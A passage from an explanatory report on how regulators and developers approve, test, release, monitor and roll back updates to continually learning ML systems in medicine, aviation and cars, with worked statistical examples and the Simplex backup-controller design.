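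Neither term specifies whether a system may learn in flight, because both describe the training data, not when training happens. EASA's first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, explicitly covered only models trained offline, before use, and frozen at approval. The second version extended the guidance to systems that collaborate with people.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE chose to start with offline learning in ARP6983/ED-324, their joint standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning.

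Learning in flight conflicts with the way authorities approve aircraft. They approve a particular design, and the evidence for it applies to every aircraft built to that design. If 200 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 200 versions of the system, and tests of one would be weak evidence about the others. After an accident, investigators would also need to reconstruct the exact version that was running.

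Airlines could still benefit from continual learning under these rules. A manufacturer could collect data from the whole fleet, update the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. The update could still cause forgetting, but the manufacturer could test for it before anyone flew with the new version.

### Road vehicles

Three complementary standards are particularly relevant to learning systems in cars, and a manufacturer can use all of them for the same vehicle.

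ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A camera system might work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. The manufacturer looks for such situations both during development and after release. An update to a continually trained model can create a new hazard even if the software has no bugs.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same concern to AI components and also covers faults in their development and hardware. UL 4600 requires a safety case for highly automated vehicles, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The manufacturer also chooses measurements that would show if an assumption in the argument was wrong, such as how often the vehicle brakes too late.

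A safety case can accommodate a model that stays frozen between updates, because the manufacturer can revise the argument and evidence for each version. A safety case for a car that learns as it drives is harder to write, because the argument would have to cover every version the model might become or show that a reliable mechanism would reject the unsafe ones. Existing certificates cannot provide such an argument for a large driving network.

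Approval is separate from these standards. In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must check whether a software update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, and go back to the approval authority if it does. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

The table compares the four sets of rules. The entries for aviation describe the approach taken so far with frozen models.

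| Rules | What may change | Main evidence | Who approves | What is monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Changes in the authorised plan, with automatic updates considered case by case | Tests against criteria fixed in advance | FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer approves each update | Harm and performance, including in patient groups |
| EU high-risk AI | Changes planned in advance, and others that aren't substantial | Documentation of accuracy, robustness and planned changes | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system | Continued compliance with the Act |
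| Aviation | The model, by approval of a new frozen version | Evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model | The aviation authority | Safety in service |
| Road vehicles | The model, with a revised safety argument for each version | Analysis of hazards, tests and a safety case | An approval authority in the EU, the manufacturer in the US | Incidents and newly discovered hazards |

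### Performance or features?

These rules mostly require evidence about performance. FDA's recommendations for testing updates cover accuracy, bias, patient groups and difficult cases, but not which features a model relies on. The agency can request more information for a particular device.

The AI Act goes slightly further by requiring, in Annex IV, that the technical documentation describe what a system is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. This could reveal much about the reasoning of a model with a few inputs, such as age and blood pressure, but it is unclear what a provider would have to show for an image network with millions of weights. Under EASA's guidance, developers should also be able to explain a model's behaviour, but an explanation does not prove that the model ignores shortcuts.

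Performance tests can miss a system's dependence on shortcuts, as they would have in Lee and colleagues' experiments with colour. Testing on data from several hospitals makes this less likely, because a mark that identifies sick patients at one hospital may be absent or meaningless at another.

Regulators have good reasons to concentrate on performance. A shortcut does little harm if it works wherever the device is used. Methods for explaining a network's decisions are also unreliable, and requiring manufacturers to submit saliency maps could produce paperwork without making devices safer. Elisha and colleagues found that methods that highlighted the right part of an image well could still be poor at resisting bias.

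A test that changes one feature at a time avoids much of this problem, because it measures both performance and reliance on that feature. A change plan could require that no more than 1% of diagnoses change when the hospital's mark is removed from the scans. If the manufacturer discovers the mark only after FDA has authorised the plan, it can still run the test and decline to release an update that fails. FDA doesn't count skipping a planned change as a departure from the plan.

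Releasing an update that removes the shortcut can be harder. If all the test data come from the first hospital, where the mark works well, the plan could block the corrected model, just as a certificate could. Suppose instead that half the test data come from a second hospital, where the mark has the opposite meaning. An original model that is right for 99% of patients at the first hospital because it uses the mark would be right for only 1% at the second and 50% overall, so a corrected model that is right for 90% at both would pass easily. A manufacturer whose protocol included only the first hospital would probably need a new submission to change the test data.

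## How is an update tested, released and watched in safety-critical use?

Developers of safety-critical systems usually train an updated model away from patients or passengers, test it, run it alongside the version in use without acting on its outputs, and release it to a few sites first. Tests can support strong claims about how the model performs on inputs like those in the test set, but this takes thousands of cases, and reusing them for later updates weakens the claims.

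### One update, step by step

Suppose several hospitals with GE scanners use a classifier that marks scans as normal or abnormal. One of them buys a Canon scanner and leaves the classifier switched off for Canon scans because it does badly on them. The developer then retrains the classifier on a mix of Canon scans and stored GE scans.

| Step | Failure it can catch | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
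| Admit and check the data | Wrong labels, damaged files, tampering, the same patient in training and test data | A list of every scan, its source and who labelled it |
| Train offline | A temporary collapse on GE images during training | The exact data, settings and weights of each version |
| Test | Forgetting, reliance on a shortcut, poor results on Canon images or in a patient group | Results against pass marks set in advance |
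| Compare with earlier versions | A slow decline over many updates | Each version's results on the same scans |
| Run silently | Inputs missing from the test set, a badly chosen threshold | A log of both versions' answers |
| Release in stages | Faulty installation, unexpected reactions from staff | Results by site and version |
| Monitor | Later changes in scanners, patients or outputs | Alarms, and what staff did about them |
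| Roll back | Further harm from a bad version | The time of the switch and a list of affected patients |

The data checks matter because later tests may not reveal bad data. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) reports that, on small image benchmarks, tampering with the data for one update can make a network worse at learning a later one, and that the damage is hard to notice at the time. The Canon update could therefore pass every test and still harm the next update. To reduce this risk, the developer can accept scans only from known hospitals, record every change to a file, and have a second person relabel a random sample. If the developer also keeps the earlier weights and data, it can retrain from a point before the bad data arrived.

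The test data should come from a separate collection. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), an early survey of the field, adds that the test set can include cases chosen to check a particular requirement, even if they would be unsuitable for training.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the developer has to show that the classifier calls fewer than 0.1% of obviously abnormal scans normal. If the true error rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of getting $n$ independent cases right in a row would be at most $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

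$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2.$$

The classifier therefore has to get all 2,995 obviously abnormal scans right. A model that doesn't meet the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Even a good model can fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time. The developer could allow one error instead, but the test would then need about 4,740 cases. The developer has to choose between these plans before testing, because adding cases after an error until the model passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

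That 5% risk applies to every update, so it adds up over a series. A developer that releases monthly updates for a year can keep the total risk at 5% by giving each update a twelfth of that, about 0.42% (a Bonferroni correction). Each test then needs 5,478 cases without an error, or 65,736 over the year if every test uses new cases. If one scan in 100 is obviously abnormal, the developer has to go through about 550,000 scans to find 5,478 of them.

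### Why reusing a test set is risky

Reusing one test set would save most of this work, but the developer could gradually fit the model to that set without seeing the scans. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learned only whether each change had passed. The starting model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and, whenever one passed, pushed the model further in that direction.

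When each test had a 10% risk of error, with no correction for repeated testing, the developer approved at least one inferior change in 75% of the simulations. The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. According to the tests, the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 by the end, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

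A stricter correction can make reuse safe. After each test, the developer may propose one update if the model passed and a different one if it failed. Over twelve tests, this gives $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2{,}048 = 4{,}095$ possible models, although the developer tests only twelve of them. Dividing the 5% by 4,095 instead of 12 raises the requirement to 11,308 cases without an error. That is far fewer than 65,736, but a model with a true error rate of 0.01% would pass only 32% of the time. The correction also assumes that the developer sees only "pass" or "fail", so it couldn't look at the scans the model got wrong.

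Feng and colleagues' own methods waste less of the permitted risk. When an update passes, they transfer its share of that risk to later tests, and they also account for how similar the updates are. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, the standard correction approved two updates on average, and the final model had an AUC of 0.75. Their best method approved 5.5 on average, and the final model had an AUC of 0.80. This method requires developers to specify in advance exactly how they would retrain the model if they ignored the test results.

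### What the test figures cover

These figures, like a certificate for a safe parameter region, cover only the population that the cases came from. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for limiting errors over a series of updates work only if the data distribution does not change.

An overall error rate can also hide a problem with one scanner. If 10% of the test cases come from the Canon scanner, an error rate of 1% on those and zero on the rest gives 0.1% overall. To support the claim for each scanner, the developer needs 2,995 cases from each. The cases must also be independent, so 2,995 images from 300 patients are much weaker evidence than one image from each of 2,995 patients.

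### Checking features as well as accuracy

The developer also has to test whether the model relies on a suspected shortcut, such as a hospital's mark on its scans. If the limit is that removing the mark changes no more than 1% of diagnoses, the model passes a test of 1,000 scans only when four or fewer diagnoses change. Five would be too many, because a model that really changed 1% of its diagnoses would have about a 7% chance of changing five or fewer.

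The developer should also repeat the original tests for each patient group. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) warns that even minor updates can shift performance in subgroups, and recommends repeating the original measures after each one.

The tests should also include corrupted images. Ashmore and colleagues describe a way to test networks used for driving by adding artificial fog or lens distortion to road images and checking that the output stays the same. If the images are scans, a radiologist must still be able to read them after the corruption. If attacks are a realistic threat, the developer can add the robust accuracy matrix.

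The developer should fix all the pass marks before seeing the results, since otherwise it could choose marks that its update meets. If an update must pass every check, no Bonferroni correction is needed. An unacceptable update violates at least one requirement, so if each check has at most a 5% chance of passing an update that violates its requirement, the unacceptable update has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, requiring a pass on every check also makes good updates more likely to fail. A good update with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

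Developers can also test the approval procedure itself. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a language model kept revising two automated analysts. One decided whether a product was biologically equivalent to a reference product, and the other decided whether to launch a new software feature. The researchers tested five deployment methods, including one with no checks and one with a fixed benchmark, and ran each method 20 times. They used independent simulations to estimate the error rate of every deployed version. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a procedure for blocking updates that only appear to be improvements and evaluates it on past clinical data.

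### Comparing an update with every earlier version

Small losses can add up if each update only has to match the latest version. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this under several approval rules. They called an update acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears) and was no more than 5 points worse on the other.

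In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the measures swapped each time. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. This kind of decline, which drug researchers call "bio-creep", happened consistently when the acceptance rule compared each update only with the latest version.

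Comparing updates only with the first version also worked badly. In a simulation where updates improved at first and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement, this rule did about as badly as approving every update. The researchers instead compared each update with every version approved so far and limited the risk of error over the whole series of updates.

This prevented bio-creep but also held back some good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, one of the stricter rules ended with performance about 4% behind the rule that used only the latest version. The stricter rules also failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing over time. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could fully review the system every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

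### Silent running and staged release

In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, the new version processes real cases but nobody acts on its answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent trials for high-risk uses of language models, partly because real users make requests that the test set didn't cover. The silent trial of Google's mammography system in London showed that its threshold was too sensitive for recent images.

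In the example, the candidate could run for a month on 2,000 GE scans and disagree with the old version on 60. A radiologist who doesn't know which version gave which answer would review those 60 and a random sample of the other scans. The sample is necessary because two versions trained on mostly the same images can make the same mistake. On the Canon scanner, the hospital would compare the candidate with its radiologists' reports.

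A randomised trial can show how doctors will respond to the new version's answers, which a silent trial can't, but it is expensive. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing data from an earlier version's trial, provided that doctors respond to both versions in the same way and that the inputs shared by both are measured identically. A new scanner may measure those inputs differently, so this saving may not be available for the Canon update.

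The developer can then release the update at one hospital before the others. Ashmore and colleagues list problems to check for at this point, including corrupted or partly loaded files and incompatible software. A model's accuracy can also change on hardware that represents numbers less precisely. For systems that can't pause, they suggest running two copies and updating the backup while the other stays in use.

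The first stage puts few patients at risk but provides little evidence about rare errors. After 299 obviously abnormal scans without an error, the hospital could claim only that the error rate was below 1%. A staged release therefore can't replace the larger test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that letting a high-stakes system affect people to find out whether it is safe only shifts the risk from the uncertainty onto them.

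### Monitoring without the right answers

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four things to monitor. For the classifier, these would be:

- the inputs, such as the size and brightness of the images;
- the environment, such as the make of scanner and the patients' ages;
- the model's internals, such as memory errors that alter its weights;
- the outputs, such as the share of scans it marks as abnormal.

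Monitoring outputs is easy, but it reveals only large changes. Suppose the classifier marks 10% of 1,000 scans a week as abnormal. The weekly count then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so an alarm for counts below 72 or above 128 would rarely go off by chance. Such an alarm would catch something like the mammography software upgrade that tripled the recall rate. But if ten of the 1,000 patients have the disease, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the weekly count by only one. To detect that fall, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, including for a random sample of patients whose scans the classifier marked as normal.

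Confirmed diagnoses can take months, so it would help to estimate accuracy without them. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tried this in a prototype that the US Navy hopes to use for tracking on ship decks. The prototype calculates several "trust scores" for each image, such as its distance from the nearest training image and the gap between the network's two highest class scores. If the scores fall too low, the prototype can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down. It also keeps a test set to check for forgetting.

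The prototype was tested on handwritten digits that rotated further over time. A network trained on rotations of 0 to 10 degrees classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. The trust scores correlated with accuracy, and the monitor raised an alarm when confidence fell too low. Retraining helped when the digits rotated slowly but not when they rotated quickly. But the paper gives the slow rate as 5 to 20 degrees per step and the fast rate as 10, so speed may not fully explain the difference. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the system's prediction and certification parts were left for future work.

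Trust scores may also fail to detect a shortcut, because a classifier that relies on a hospital's mark can be wrong with high confidence on scans that closely resemble its training images.

### Rolling back

Rolling back means returning to the previous version, so the developer needs to keep that version's weights, threshold and supporting software, and to rehearse the switch before release. The hospital also needs a record of which version processed each scan to recheck the patients whose scans the faulty version processed.

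The right fallback depends on the scanner. For GE scans, the hospital can return to the old version. That version never worked well on Canon scans, so radiologists should read those without the classifier.

### Which safety claims does an update invalidate?

An assurance case, such as the safety case that UL 4600 requires for automated vehicles, links each safety claim to its evidence. Each of the eight steps contributes some of this evidence. An update doesn't invalidate the whole case, but the developer has to work out which claims depended on the old model. For the Canon update, the result might look like this:

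| Claim | Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier meets its error limit on GE scans | Test results | Needs a new test, because the weights changed |
| It meets the limit on Canon scans | None before the update | A new claim that needs its own cases |
| The hospital's mark doesn't affect diagnoses | Tests with the mark removed | Needs a new test |
| The monitor notices when the classifier becomes unreliable | A comparison of trust scores with accuracy | Needs a new comparison, because the new weights give different scores |
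| Each result reaches the right patient's record | Tests of the hospital's software | Still holds if the classifier's inputs and outputs keep the same format and meaning |
| Staff can return to the previous version | A rehearsal | Needs another rehearsal |

Goodman and colleagues build some of this into their prototype. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserved one only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserved set has failed them or, if the operator allows it, is worse than the active set. A human supervisor must also approve the replacement unless the operator has turned that requirement off. Testing against the standards provides new evidence about the classifier's performance, but the developer would still have to check that the trust scores track the new network's accuracy.

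In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed twelve methods for assuring a deployed model, only two of which concerned updates. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call for "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from use can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. For example, a distribution shift can invalidate the tests that set a monitor's alarm level, even if it doesn't make the system unsafe straight away.

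Their proposal gives each component a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what its outputs must satisfy. If an updated component still meets its contract, the developer may need new evidence only for that component. An update that changes what the outputs mean, such as changing the classifier's score from the probability of disease to urgency, may invalidate several later claims.

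This saves work only if the contract covers everything that matters. A classifier could forget everything about GE scans and still satisfy a contract that only requires a score between 0 and 1. If the contract also requires a minimum sensitivity on GE scans, the developer has to test that again. Zheng and colleagues say developers still need principled rules for carrying evidence over after a change.

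### A simple controller as a backup

A radiologist has time to review a doubtful scan, but a robot or a car may need a correction within a fraction of a second. For this, the Simplex design pairs a learning controller with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches control to the simple one when the system gets too close to danger. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe, so it can be slow and cautious. In a car, it might just apply the brakes. Updates change only the learning controller, so they don't invalidate the proof about the simple controller.

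Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, applied this design to machines that learn while they operate. Their SeC-Learning Machine has a "student", which is the learning controller, and a "teacher", which is the simple one. If the vector $s$ describes the machine's state, such as its position and speed, the machine is safe while

$$s^{\top} P s \le 1,$$

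where $P$ is a fixed matrix that sets the size and shape of the safe region. The teacher takes over when $s^{\top} P s$ reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$ below 1, and stays in control for a fixed number of steps. For a cart that must stay within 1 metre of a point, $s$ could be its distance from that point and $P$ could be 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.65$, the teacher would take over at about 0.81 metres.

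The teacher steers towards a target further inside the safe region. At each step, a measure of the distance to the target shrinks to at most $\beta$ times its previous value. If $\beta$ is 0.8, it takes at most eleven steps to get below a tenth of the starting value. The teacher's actions also replace the student's unsafe ones in the replay buffer, so the student learns from the correction.

Cao and colleagues first tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained the student with randomly varying friction, then moved it to a second simulation with friction outside that range, as a substitute for a real machine. After two to five further rounds of learning, the student with a teacher stayed in the safe region. The pretrained student and a student that kept learning without a teacher both left it.

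The researchers then tested a real four-legged robot. The student had trained in simulation at 0.6 metres per second and had to walk at 0.35. With the teacher, the robot stayed within its safety limits in all five reported rounds (the first, fifth, tenth, 15th and 20th), which lasted 15 seconds each. Neither the pretrained student nor one that had learned for 20 rounds without a teacher stayed within them. When the researchers switched the teacher off in the 20th round, the student still walked safely. The results are encouraging, but the five rounds with the teacher cover only 75 seconds of walking by one robot.

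For longer periods, the safety claim depends on a mathematical guarantee, which makes several assumptions:

- The machine starts inside the safe region.
- The teacher has a model of the machine's physics, and the difference between the model and reality changes only gradually as the state changes, within a known bound.
- The teacher's calculations, which take about 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, finish in time.
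- The student can't take the machine from below the threshold to outside the safe region between two checks.

The bound in the second assumption limits how quickly the difference changes, but not how large it is. A steady sideways push doesn't change, so it satisfies the bound, but it can keep the robot from reaching the target. If the teacher halves the remaining distance at each step and the push adds 0.1, the robot settles at a distance of 0.2. The guarantee therefore also requires the difference to be zero at the target. It covers only surprises that meet these conditions, although Cao and colleagues say that their machine can learn to tolerate "unknown unknowns".

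The scan classifier has no equivalent backup, because no simple, verified program can read a scan. The hospital can withhold the classifier's answer and leave the scan to a radiologist, but only if the monitor detects a problem.
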